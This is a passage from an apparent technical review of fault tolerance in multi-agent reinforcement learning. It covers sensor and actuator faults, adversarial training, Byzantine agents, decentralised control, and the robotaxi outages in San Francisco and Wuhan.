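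| Communication between inverters | No noise | 0.5% noise | 1% noise | Increase at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7719 | 0.7728 | 0.7751 | 0.41% |
| Five separate groups | 0.7575 | 0.7580 | 0.7598 | 0.30% |
| Two large, overlapping groups | 0.7211 | 0.7215 | 0.7233 | 0.31% |
| All 13 connected | 0.6987 | 0.6987 | 0.6994 | 0.10% |

Noise raised the cost by less than half a percent in every case, and raised it least when all the inverters shared their readings. A controller with 13 readings depends less on any one of them and can better distinguish situations that produce similar readings at its own bus.

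The test was mild, though, because the inverters moved only a tenth of the way towards their new setting at each iteration, which smooths out errors that keep changing but not a constant bias. The cost is also a total, so it does not show whether any bus left its permitted range. These controllers learned from worked examples rather than by trial and error, and their design guarantees stability in a simplified grid model. A team trained by MARL might therefore react differently.

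### Four vehicles at a motorway merge

*Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2025) studied larger errors in a team that did learn by trial and error. Four simulated vehicles, some on a single-lane main road and some on a slip road, had to merge without colliding. They shared one policy, trained with MADDPG, and each observed up to four neighbours. In the fault tests, one randomly chosen vehicle received incorrect readings of one neighbour's position and speed. A learned adversary set the size and direction of the error, within a limit.

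In one run, vehicle 4 perceived vehicle 2 as further back and slower than it was, and braked to avoid a collision that was not going to happen. The error spread to vehicles 1 and 3, which then braked as well, although their own readings were correct. When the error went the other way, vehicle 4 perceived a larger gap than there was and hit vehicle 2 two time steps later.

Without faults, a standard MADDPG team collided in 11.3% of runs. When Shi and colleagues trained and tested the same method with adversarial faults, it collided in 22.9%. The collision rate fell to 15.1%, mainly because the critics were given the true readings during training. Adding a network with a memory, which detects faulty readings and estimates the correct ones, lowered the rate to 12.5%.

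Shi and colleagues describe this as close to fault-free performance, but their further tests are less reassuring. The best policy from six training runs collided in 2.4% of test runs without faults and 10.4% with random faults. The scenario was deliberately hard, with strict rules on the distance between vehicles, but a baseline that crashes in one run out of nine is still far from ready for the road.

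In another test, against a standard team trained on random faults, the adversary lowered the average reward from −1.26 to −4.91, but collisions fell from 21.2% to 18.4%. The adversary had learned to reduce the reward by slowing the vehicles. An adversary that learns to minimise reward is therefore a weak test of safety, and a tester who wants to find collisions should reward the adversary for causing them.

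### Why one error can affect many agents

In the merging example, the error spread through the vehicles' behaviour. Errors can also spread through shared data, such as the regional feeds on the 33-bus network. If all the inverters share their readings, a false one reaches every agent. Yuan and colleagues found that communication helps against independent random errors, but they did not test a false reading sent to the whole team. Taher and Sarwat (2026) also highlight this reliance on shared measurements and communication in *Vulnerability Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Distributed Secondary Voltage Control in Microgrids*.

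Sensor errors have a much larger combined effect when they are identical across devices than when they are independent. Suppose sensor errors cause each of N inverters to get its reactive power wrong by a typical amount σ. If the mistakes are independent, some cancel out and the typical total is σ√N, or about 2.4σ for six inverters. If all the inverters make the same mistake, the total is Nσ, or 6σ for six inverters.

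Parameter sharing makes identical mistakes more likely, because agents with the same network respond to the same false input in much the same way. Li and colleagues add that sharing can also make a team more vulnerable because a shared policy relies on the other agents behaving as it would, and this no longer holds once some of them receive false readings. In their experiments, sharing generally reduced robustness, although it helped when the agents were alike. These results combine sensor errors with other perturbations, so they do not isolate the effect of bad readings.

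### Redundant sensors and bad-data checks

The most direct remedy is to install more sensors. With three meters at a bus, the controller can use the middle reading and ignore one that is badly wrong. If each meter fails independently 1% of the time, at least two are down at once only about 0.03% of the time. But if all three send their readings through one communication link that fails 1% of the time, the controller still loses all three readings 1% of the time.

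Operators can also check a reading against physics. If the voltage upstream is 1.02 and the known power flows should raise it by 0.02 along the line, a reading of 1.00 at the far end is suspect. State estimation does this for a whole network, but it needs an accurate record of the lines and more measurements than the minimum required to calculate the network's state. Local grids often have neither. Hoppe and colleagues note that slow smart-meter installation and limits on access to customer data leave operators with few readings. An attacker who changes several readings so that they agree with each other may still pass the check.

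### Training on false readings

Developers can expose the policy to bad readings during training. In *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, Chung and Zhang (2026) did this with a single agent that controls 20 solar inverters, along with batteries, capacitors and voltage regulators, on a simulated 123-bus network. Their attacks changed the voltage readings by up to 0.1, twice the permitted deviation of 0.05. One attack calculated the errors in a single step, and a stronger one refined them over 20 steps.

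An agent trained on clean data had 650 voltage violations in 50 simulated days even without an attack. The single-step attack raised this to 3,000 and the stronger attack to 5,437. The single-step attack lowered the reward more despite causing fewer violations, so reward was again a misleading measure of danger. After training against the stronger attack, the agent had no violations under either attack. After training against the single-step attack instead, it had none under that attack but 257 under the stronger one.

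Adversarial training takes more computing because the attack must be recalculated throughout training, and Chung and Zhang say it may slow learning slightly. The agent trained against the stronger attack also operated its equipment about 40% more often when it faced the other attack, at 8.7 switches an hour instead of 6.2, which would wear out real devices sooner. Its reward on clean data was slightly better than the ordinary agent's, perhaps because the attacks made it practise in harder conditions. But the test attacks had the same size limit as those in training, so the zeros are little evidence of how it would handle larger errors.

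Training a controller on random sensor errors may not prepare it for errors that an adversary chooses. Pan, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Power System Control with Adversarial Training*, found this pattern with power line disconnections instead of sensor errors. Under attack from a learned adversary, a competition-winning controller lasted 46 steps out of a possible 864. It lasted 24 steps after further training with random disconnections, and 333 after training against the learned adversary.

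### Reconstructing a faulty reading

A controller can also estimate what a faulty sensor should have shown from neighbouring sensors or earlier readings. Shi and colleagues' memory network, which uses each vehicle's recent observations, reduced the average position error from 9.10 to 3.36 metres and the average speed error from 3.46 to 1.45 metres per second. The remaining position error could still matter when vehicles merge closely.

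Sudden errors are easier to detect than gradual ones. When a neighbour's position jumped by 6 metres, the network detected the fault immediately and estimated the position to within 0.8 metres. When the error grew by 1 metre per time step, the network did not detect the fault until the error reached 4 metres.

Overall, the network detected 95.8% of the faulty readings and flagged only 37 of 59,748 correct ones. But about 14% of the readings in this test were faulty, far more than one would hope for in service. If one reading in 10,000 were faulty, the same error rates would produce more than 600 false alarms for every 96 real ones. A controller that switches to its fallback at every alarm would often do so unnecessarily.

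Correcting sensor readings against earlier ones can mislead the controller when the system has changed. *Exploring the Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Emergency Control* (Wan et al., 2022) proposes a defence for emergency grid control that corrects observations according to how far they are from the preceding ones. A line failure also makes the readings jump. If the defence treats the jump as bad data and smooths it away, the controller will keep acting as if the line were still working. Developers therefore need to test such a defence on real equipment failures as well as on false readings.

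## What happens when an actuator fails or an agent stops cooperating?

A team of agents with perfect sensors can still fail if its equipment does not carry out commands. An inverter may fail to apply a new setting, a drone may lose a motor, or an attacker may take control of one agent. The other agents must then work with one that no longer behaves as it did in training.

### How an action can go wrong

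Suppose the policy for one inverter on the 33-bus feeder outputs a = −0.6, a command to absorb 60% of the reactive power available. The table shows what the inverter might do instead. (The figures are invented.)

| Fault | Executed action | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | The same value at every step | 0.3, so the inverter injects instead of absorbing |
| Weakened | k × a, with k below 1 | −0.3 if k is 0.5 |
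| Offset | a + b, with b constant | −0.5 if b is 0.1 |
| Delayed | An earlier command | −0.1, the command from nine minutes ago |
| Random | Any permitted value | Anything from −0.8 to 0.8 |
| Dead | 0 | No reactive power |
| Other ends | The output of a different policy | 0.8, if an attacker wants to raise the voltage |

The last row does not require an attacker. An inverter's owner might change its software to earn more from selling power, for example.

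Real actuator faults are often partial or gradual. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) gives the examples of a propeller that slowly loses thrust as marine growth builds up on it and a valve that jams partly open. Several actuators can also degrade at once, by different amounts.

Actuator errors can also disrupt training when robots pool their experience. Zhao, Peña Queralta and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap in Collaborative Multi-Robot Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated 30 robot arms that learned one shared policy for reaching an object. They gave 5, 15 or 25 of the arms errors of 5 to 10 millimetres. Sensor errors disrupted training less than actuator errors did, and performance dropped sharply when half the arms had a large actuator offset. The experiment tested only shared learning, because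 the arms never worked on a task together.

### A blend of two policies

A common way to model a faulty agent is to mix its intended policy with a faulty one. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) did this for a single controller: at each step, with probability α, an adversary takes over and performs the worst possible action. Li, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, use a similar formula for teams. The policy that agent i actually carries out is

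π̄ᵢ = (1 − θᵢ)πᵢ + θᵢπ̂ᵢ

where πᵢ is the intended policy and π̂ᵢ the faulty one. Here θᵢ is 0 for a healthy agent and 1 for a faulty one, and it stays fixed for the whole episode. The other agents do not know its value. "Byzantine" is a computing term for a component that may do anything at all while the others cannot tell which component it is.

With α = 0.1, about one action in ten goes wrong, as with a loose connection, whereas with θᵢ = 1, every action goes wrong until the episode ends. Both versions can represent every row of the table with a suitable faulty policy π̂ᵢ, so test results depend heavily on which policy the tester picks.

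*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) instead adds a limited error δ to each action, so that the system carries out a + δ. This is a good model of noise and small offsets, which Li and colleagues found that some training algorithms and settings tolerate better than others. However, it is a poor model of a stuck actuator. If an inverter is stuck at 0.8 when the policy calls for −0.8, the error is 1.6, the full range of the action, and a limit large enough to include that error would allow any behaviour.

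### Why healthy partners are poor preparation

In a simple example, two inverters, A and B, must together absorb 10 units of reactive power on a sunny afternoon. The team's penalty is the square of the shortfall, (10 − q_A − q_B)². In training, B always absorbed 5 units in this much sun, so A learned to absorb 5 as well, and the penalty was 0.

Then B's reactive-power control fails while its panels keep feeding in power, and the penalty rises to 25. A could bring the penalty back to 0 by absorbing all 10 units, if it has the capacity. A's voltage reading may show that something is wrong, but its training never included that voltage in that much sun, so training has not shaped its response. A may absorb more, carry on as before or do the opposite of what is needed.

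Adding faults to training helps little if A cannot detect them. Suppose B fails in 10% of training episodes. If A cannot detect the failures, the best it can do is absorb 5.5 units every time, which lowers the average penalty from 2.5 to 2.25. If A can detect them, it absorbs 5 units when B works and 10 when B fails, and the penalty is always 0.

*Towards Fault Tolerance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Pei and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by the group behind the motorway merging study, tested how a failure affects three simulated robots chasing a fourth. The robots trained with MADDPG and without faults. They caught the target in 87.2% of tests when all three worked, but in only 38.2% when one failed at the fifth step. In one run, the two remaining robots got close to the target, then wandered in a corner until it escaped. Two robots would probably catch the target less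 often than three however well they had trained, so some of the drop comes from having one robot fewer rather than from the training.

Li, Guo and colleagues' agents each estimate the probability that a teammate is faulty and update it by Bayes' rule with each new observation. Suppose agent A initially puts the probability that B is faulty at 1%, and an odd voltage reading is nine times as likely if B is faulty as if it is not. The probability rises to 8% after one such reading, 45% after two and 88% after three. Three readings would take nine minutes on the feeder.

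Li, Guo and colleagues prove that, as time goes to infinity, agents that update their beliefs do at least as well as agents that guard against every teammate from the start. The proof does not cover the first few minutes after a fault, when the beliefs may still be wrong. It also assumes that the faulty agent stays the same throughout the episode, and their experiments allow only one faulty agent.

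### MARTA: choosing when an agent fails

Training on random faults is inefficient because most of them do little harm. A car that brakes for no reason on an empty road delays only itself, but at a busy junction it may cause a crash. *Learning Robust Multi-Agent Policies via Selective Adversarial Fault Induction* (Mguni, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces MARTA, a method that learns when a fault would do the most damage.

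MARTA adds two learners to the team during training. At each step, a switcher picks one agent to fail or leaves them all alone. If it picks an agent, an adversary replaces that agent's action, either with a random one or with one chosen to hurt the team. The switcher tries to maximise

−E[Σ γᵗ(rₜ + c·fₜ)]

where rₜ is the team's reward and fₜ is 1 when a fault is active and 0 otherwise. The cost c makes the switcher selective. If c is 5, a fault that takes 20 from the team's future reward gains the switcher 15, while a fault that takes only 1 loses it 4. As c approaches zero, the switcher can profit from causing faults everywhere, which tends to make the team overcautious. Another version replaces the cost with a fixed budget of faults.

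On a simulated road network, the switcher concentrated its faults at junctions and where cars enter and leave. Mguni and colleagues also prove that the training game has a single solution and that their learning procedure reaches it. The proof covers value tables and linear approximations, but not the neural networks used in the experiments.

The experiments used MARTA on top of QMIX and VDN, two algorithms that estimate the value of a team's joint action by combining a separate estimate from each agent. The tasks were driving through junctions without crashing, gathering food that may need several agents to lift, chasing a target, and fighting small battles in the video game StarCraft II. Teams had three to eight agents, and the chance of a fault at each step ranged from 10% to 60%. The table gives average final rewards over three training runs.

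| Task | QMIX | QMIX with MARTA | VDN | VDN with MARTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junctions | −54.2 | −48.2 | −40.1 | −24.9 |
| Food gathering | 0.65 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Chase | 395 | 480 | 347 | 420 |
| StarCraft, three units | 1.14 | 2.45 | 2.57 | 5.57 |

MARTA helped in every case, including two larger StarCraft battles, where the gains were 9% to 25%. The largest gain, 117% for VDN in the three-unit battle, is among the least certain because the standard deviation of the VDN score without MARTA was 3.14, more than the score itself.

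A version of MARTA that triggered faults at random times did much worse than the version with the learned switcher. Mguni and colleagues also compared MARTA with Li, Guo and colleagues' method. The two performed about equally when the same agent could fail in training and testing, but MARTA did better when any agent could fail at any step.

Mguni and colleagues name stuck actuators among the faults they want to address, but they did not test a stuck, weakened or delayed actuator. The faulty agents in their tests behaved either randomly or as harmfully as possible. The faults were also brief, because whether an agent failed was drawn independently at each step. If an agent fails with a probability of 10% per step, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is one in ten billion, whereas a real inverter can stay stuck for days.

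The penalty c leaves the team untrained for some mild faults, although in theory training against the most harmful behaviour should cover them too. The switcher gains nothing by causing a fault that does less than c of harm at each step. A weakened inverter might do that little harm at each step and still waste a lot of energy over a month.

### Training on what follows a fault

Shi and colleagues' 2024 method deals with two problems. A failed agent fills its teammates' inputs with meaningless numbers, and the steps after a fault vary so much that the training data contain few examples of any one situation.

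For the first, they add an attention module, a part of the network that decides how much weight to give each piece of information. It assigns teammate j a score xⱼ and converts the scores into weights:

wⱼ = exp(xⱼ) / Σ exp(xₖ)

If three teammates each have a score of 2, each gets a third of the weight. If one fails and its score drops to −2, its weight falls to about 1% and the other two share the rest. In this way, the critic learns to ignore the failed agent. The actor sometimes needs to attend to the failed agent instead. In one task, a robot had to go back to a failed teammate and recover what it was carrying, and the actor's attention shifted to the failed robot and stayed there until the recovery was complete.

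To address the second difficulty, the algorithm ranks stored steps by how badly the network currently handles them and samples the worst more often. In the simplest version, the probability of drawing the step ranked n is proportional to 1/n, so with four stored steps the probabilities are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. Late in training, the algorithm drew steps that came after a fault nearly 30% more often than uniform sampling would have. On the hardest task, in which the robots patrol an area and must pursue an enemy that disables one of them, the method had difficulty learning anything useful without this change.

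Shi and colleagues compared the attention method with three others on the simpler tasks: MADDPG trained with faults, MADDPG with separate critics for each fault, and M3DDPG, which trains each agent against worst-case changes in its teammates' actions. The attention method did best overall, but separate critics did better in one case. In another test, the trained team completed 77.0% to 84.6% of its tasks, depending on when the fault occurred, and 84.1% with no fault. The paper does not name the task for these figures, so they are only roughly comparable with the drop to 38.2%.

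Every fault in these experiments left one robot unable to move, sense or communicate. The other robots did not have to detect the failure, because their observations labelled each teammate as normal, out of range or failed. A robot that drifted off course while still reporting its position would be labelled incorrectly.

More recent work suggests that a team trained at many different sizes may not need to train on faults. Lamenza, Olivieri de Souza and Endler (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-UAV Data Harvesting Under Variable Team Sizes*, simulated one to eight drones collecting data from up to 36 ground sensors. A policy trained with varying team sizes but no mid-flight losses completed 99.7% of missions when losses were frequent and 99.6% when there were none, taking about 31 seconds in both cases. Adding losses to the training brought no consistent benefit. A policy trained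 only with teams of five did much worse as losses became more frequent.

This makes sense for a task in which losing one of five drones leaves a working team of four. It would not teach a robot to go back for a failed teammate's cargo, because that job exists only after a fault. The setup was also favourable, since a lost drone vanished from its teammates' observations at once and communication was always reliable. Lamenza and colleagues did only one training run per condition, and they leave partial faults and intermittent communication to future work.

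### Finding the fault first

The classical approach to failed actuators, which long predates learned controllers, is fault detection and isolation, followed by reconfiguration. In the two-inverter example, a model predicts how far the voltage should fall when B absorbs 5 units. If the voltage doesn't change, the gap between prediction and measurement signals a fault. The pattern of gaps at several buses shows that the fault lies with B, not A. The control system then switches to a backup rule that has A absorb all 10 units.

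An engineer can test each alarm and backup rule separately, and the alarm shows the operator what to repair. If a team of learned controllers compensates well for a weak inverter, operators may not notice the problem until a second inverter fails.

The drawback, as *Privileged Critic Training* points out, is that each type of fault needs its own signature, and combinations of faults soon become too numerous for a lookup table. If each of six inverters can be stuck, weak or dead, there are 18 single faults but 4,095 possible combinations.

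*Privileged Critic Training* instead proposes training one policy across many faults and giving only the critic data on how badly each actuator is damaged. The policy then needs no fault sensors in operation, and the paper identifies the critic's extra information as the main reason the policy can handle faults.

Stronger guarantees are possible if the controllers have an accurate model of the system. In *A Regret Minimization Approach to Multi-Agent Control* (Ghai, Madhushani et al., 2022), each controller sees what every actuator did at the previous step, so it can subtract the predicted effect of those actions and treat the remainder as an outside disturbance. If A instead wrongly assumed that B had absorbed its 5 units, it would mistake B's absence for a disturbance and adapt incorrectly.

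"A Regret Minimization Approach to Multi-Agent Control" proves a limit on a team's regret, which is its extra average cost compared with the best fixed joint policy in hindsight. The team's regret is at most the sum of the agents' individual regrets plus some small terms, and a similar limit holds for the working agents after an actuator breaks. The paper also tests the method in a simulation of an aircraft with spare control surfaces and one controller disabled. Under one pattern of disturbances, the ordinary version of the method lost control of the aircraft, while the multi-agent version kept it stable.

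The proof requires known dynamics, a well-behaved cost function and accurate reports of what each actuator did. The dynamics of local grids are often unknown, and a stuck inverter that reports its command instead of its actual output would violate the reporting requirement. Even with a limit on average cost, individual voltages can also go out of range.

### Does spreading control over many agents make it safer?

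If a central controller breaks or an attacker captures it, the whole system may go down. Ding and Pournaras argue that a team of decentralised learners should degrade more gracefully. Each agent already works with partial information and a few neighbours, so when one junction's traffic controller fails, the others face a fairly familiar situation. They can also keep learning while they operate, which matters because a closed junction changes the traffic around it.

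Some arithmetic shows both the appeal of this argument and its limits. A central controller that is down 0.1% of the time leaves the whole network without control for about nine hours a year. With 100 local controllers that are each down 0.1% of the time, independently, a total loss is practically impossible. But at least one of them is down 9.5% of the time, or about 35 days a year. Spreading control replaces rare total failures with frequent partial ones, which is an improvement only if the remaining agents cope with them. (A storm or a shared software fault can also bring many agents down together.)

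The remaining agents may not cope when one is lost. Shi and colleagues' three chasing robots operated without a central controller, yet losing one more than halved their success rate. The robots were trained centrally, so the result does not directly test fully decentralised learning.

Ding and Pournaras make their case conditional on solving two problems. One is credit assignment, or working out how much each agent contributed to a shared result. In the example of the two inverters, suppose A absorbs 5 units, B absorbs none and both receive a penalty of 25. The penalty would have been 0 if A had absorbed 10 or if B had absorbed 5, so A cannot tell from the penalty alone whether to change its own behaviour.

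A central trainer can work out one agent's effect by recalculating the result with only that agent's action changed. A local learner has to estimate this effect from the data its neighbours send. Errors in the estimate can be serious after a road accident, when a junction may have to hold a longer queue so that the rest of the road can clear. A junction controller that learns only to shorten its own queue will send more traffic into the jam.

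The other problem is communication. Messages take time, use limited bandwidth and sometimes get lost, so an agent may act on outdated information about the system. One failure can also cut several links. In Shi and colleagues' chase, the middle robot could be the only link between the other two, so they lost contact with each other when it failed. Agents also need messages to assign credit, and they are most likely to lose them during a disruption.

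When agents share what they have learned, a faulty agent can also mislead its neighbours. If a junction averages its own network weights with those of three neighbours, and one neighbour adds 4 to every weight it sends, the average shifts by 1 in each round. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) simulates such an attack on ten agents that are learning to form a circle. Its defence relies on spare connections between agents, with a required redundancy of 2F + 1 for F corrupted links. The logic resembles a majority vote, in which F + 1 true copies outnumber F false ones. Spare connections cost money, and a storm may knock them out.

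An agent can also act harmfully while sending honest messages. *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* (2026) notes that existing defences against harmful actions mostly assume a specified attack and prepare for it in advance. Much less is known about how a team should learn while a hidden attacker is acting alongside it. This gap is serious for Ding and Pournaras's proposal because the agents would keep learning from data that the attacker helps to produce. Ding and Pournaras suggest that agents make smaller updates, rely on trusted local information or switch to cautious behaviour when learning or communication becomes unreliable, but they have not tested these measures.

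### A grid game in which more AI made things worse

Tapia, Colbert-Kelly and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, offer a different warning. Their model has two kinds of player. Generators decide how much power to produce, and aggregators decide how much to take for their customers. The score for the whole grid is

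welfare = benefits to aggregators − generation costs − λ × |mismatch between supply and demand|

where λ is large enough that nobody can afford to ignore the mismatch. Communication faults cut some players off in each round. One randomly chosen player then gets the chance to change its decision, and picks action a with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T·u(a)) / Σ exp(T·u(a′))

where u(a) is the player's own payoff and the sum runs over all the actions it can consider. A high T makes the best action very likely, but a bad one always remains possible.

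Tapia and colleagues model AI as an advantage that some players have. In the version that caused trouble, players with AI could consider every possible action, while players without it could consider only small changes to their current action. The researchers ran 50 simulations of 1,000 rounds for each mix of players.

| Players who can make large changes | Typical result |
|---|---|
| None | Settles at a welfare of about −970,000 |
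| One or three generators, and as many aggregators | Settles at about −15,000 or −16,000 |
| More of them | Rises faster, but a growing number of runs fall towards about −4,500,000 |

A few AI players helped greatly, but too many made the grid unstable. Runs that fell to the lowest level did not recover. Tapia and colleagues give three conditions for this result: the AI players' actions are unconstrained, enough players use AI, and clearly inefficient decisions sometimes occur. They also tried giving AI players faster decisions, more reliable communication or a better chance of picking the best action, but none of these caused the same decline.

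The proposed explanation is that a player limited to small changes can make only small mistakes, which the next player can correct. If an AI player makes a 60-megawatt error and the others can each move by only 5 megawatts, repairing it takes 12 correct moves in a row, and another large error may come first.

The rule for choosing actions may also contribute. Suppose T is 1 and every action except the best has a payoff 5 points lower. A player with ten of these worse actions chooses one of them 6% of the time, while a player with 200 does so 57% of the time, simply because there are more of them. A real optimiser would not normally choose so much worse just because it had more options.

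The model is far simpler than a real grid, with no power lines that can overload and no cascading failures. Its players pursue their own payoffs rather than being trained as a team for a shared reward, and its "AI" is a longer list of options rather than a learned policy. Tapia and colleagues could not fully reproduce the earlier model they built on, and their version fell to the same low level even before they split the players into those with and without AI. Real system operators can also coordinate many players at once, which Tapia and colleagues suggest might restore the higher level. The game therefore does not show that using AI across most of a grid would make the grid less efficient.

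It does give a reason to limit how far any one agent can move its setting in a single step. The inverters in Yuan and colleagues' study already moved only a tenth of the distance to their new setting each time. But such a limit slows the response to a real fault. If inverter A can change by only one unit every three minutes, it needs 15 minutes to take over the 5 units that B no longer absorbs. That would break the requirement suggested earlier for a stuck inverter, which allows the voltage to be out of range for no more than six minutes.

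## What do natural disasters and city-wide outages demand?

A stuck inverter or a noisy meter leaves the rest of the system intact, but an earthquake, a storm or a city-wide power cut breaks many components for the same reason. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Because meters and radio masts also need electricity, agents can lose their data and their contact with each other at the same time as they lose lines and inverters.

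The grid may also split into islands, sections that still have power but are no longer connected to each other. Each island has to balance its own supply and demand. If a fallen line cuts the 33-bus feeder in two, an inverter on one side can no longer correct the voltage on the other, even though it learned to do so in training.

### Why spare equipment fails together

Suppose several power lines supply a town, any one of them can carry the whole load, and each is out of service 1% of the time. If the lines fail independently, all k of them are out for a share 0.01ᵏ of the time. Now suppose that storms cause some of the failures. The share becomes

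P = (1 − s)pᵏ + s·qᵏ

where s is the share of time with a storm overhead, q is the chance that a given line is out during a storm, and p is the chance in calm weather. Let s be 0.1%, or about nine hours a year, and let q be 50%. Setting p at 0.95% keeps each line's average at 1%. (All these numbers are invented.)

| Lines | Time per year with no supply, independent failures | Time per year with no supply, with storms |
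|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 3 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 66 minutes |
| 4 | 0.3 seconds | 33 minutes |

Each line's records look the same in both columns, so an operator who checks the lines one by one can't tell which column applies. With storms, adding a fourth line only halves the time without supply. Replacing one of the three overhead lines with an underground cable that is out 1% of the time, whatever the weather, would cut the 66 minutes to less than two.

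Training on independent faults also prepares controllers poorly for a storm. In a simulated grid with 20 lines, each with an independent 1% chance of being out at every step, five or more lines are out together about once in 730,000 steps, or seven years of five-minute steps. Even then, the lost lines are scattered across the grid, whereas a storm takes out neighbouring lines.

### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

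A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. At one point 130,000 customers had no electricity, according to Fortune (2025), and traffic lights went dark at major intersections. Alphabet's Waymo had hundreds of robotaxis in the area.

Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote worker and waits for the answer before going. The worker advises the car on the safest action but does not drive it (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025). Three days after the blackout, Waymo wrote in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it had introduced these checks out of caution during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. During the blackout, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals, but confirmation requests spiked, creating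 a backlog that delayed the answers. The waiting cars added to the congestion.

According to Waymo's filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (Waymo, 2026), the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable trouble for some hours. At about 3 p.m., Waymo began recalling cars to their depots because its own facilities were losing power. Requests rose well above usual at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m. A four-hour test of the fleet under dark signals could have ended before the trouble began.

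Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. Over 96% of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and staff or emergency workers retrieved the remaining cars manually. The city's count of at least 63 manual retrievals is consistent with this, because 63 is just under 4% of 1,593. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it appears to have mistaken the number of stops for the number of cars.

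The number of stops does not measure how often the cars failed at dark signals. Some stops were ordinary waits in traffic or reactions to other drivers, and Waymo says it cannot always tell afterwards whether a car needed the help. The count also leaves out stops shorter than two minutes.

At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, according to SFCTA's summary of a public hearing on 2 March 2026. An ambulance lost 40 minutes, and cars blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the blackout. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reported that emergency staff who phoned Waymo waited on hold for 53 minutes in at least one case. Waymo's phone line for emergency services was therefore overloaded, as was its remote assistance.

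Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car as a separate case. The cars were not trained as a team, but coordination would have been useful here.

### When every car asks at once

A team of remote workers that easily handles a fleet's requests on a normal day can be overwhelmed in a blackout. Suppose 800 cars share ten remote workers, who take an average of one minute per request. On a normal day, each car asks for help once every four hours, so the workers receive 200 requests an hour and could answer 600. If requests arrive at random, only about one in 400 has to wait.

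During the blackout, each moving car asks 1.5 times an hour, or 0.025 times a minute. With all 800 cars moving, that makes 20 requests a minute, twice what the workers can answer. A queue forms, but its growth slows because a car that is already waiting sends no further requests. If B is the number of cars waiting for an answer after t minutes, then

dB/dt = 0.025(800 − B) − 10

where the first term is the number of new requests per minute and the second is the number of answers.

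| Minutes since the surge began | Cars waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 88 | 9 minutes |
| 30 | 211 | 21 minutes |
| 60 | 311 | 31 minutes |
| Long run | 400 | 40 minutes |

In the long run, half the fleet stands still, mostly at junctions, while all ten workers answer requests as fast as they can. The real situation could be worse, because stationary cars hold up traffic and give other cars more reasons to ask for help.

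Twenty workers could just about keep up, but on a normal day they would be busy only a sixth of the time. If the cars sent requests a fifth as often, the original ten workers would receive 240 an hour and have time to spare.

Waymo chose mainly to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark a region as blacked out, which tells the cars why the signals are dark. Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, quotes a product director saying that cars in such a region don't need to contact remote assistance. Waymo has also added an internal alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, so staff can act earlier. At the hearing, it reported more training for the people who answer its emergency line and a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. It declined to disclose how many remote workers it has per car, so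 outsiders cannot repeat the calculation with real numbers.

These changes suit another blackout better than an earthquake, in which cars might encounter rubble, closed roads and people directing traffic by hand. Marking a region as blacked out does not help a car handle any of these. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that after a badly handled blackout, regulators should demand proof that the company can handle an earthquake. Koopman also told Fortune (2025) that the failure was in operational management, not the cars' software. This fairly describes the backlog of requests, but the software determined how often the cars sent them.

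If every grid controller hands over to a human dispatcher when its readings look unfamiliar, a storm will make them all hand over within minutes, which could overload the dispatchers. A requirement that includes a human fallback should therefore state how many agents may use it at once and what an agent does if nobody answers.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

A fleet can also stop without an outside disaster. Late on 31 March 2026, robotaxis from the Chinese company Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped in the middle of roads across Wuhan. The Reuters story in The Standard, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, reports that police blamed a "system failure" and that a traffic officer said at least 100 cars were involved. Carscoops later reported about 200.

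Police reported no injuries, although other vehicles hit some of the stopped cars. Passengers could open the doors, but some were afraid to get out in heavy traffic. One passenger stayed in the car for an hour and then called the police, who found someone to drive it to a safe place (Insurance Journal, 2026). Local media reported waits of nearly two hours.

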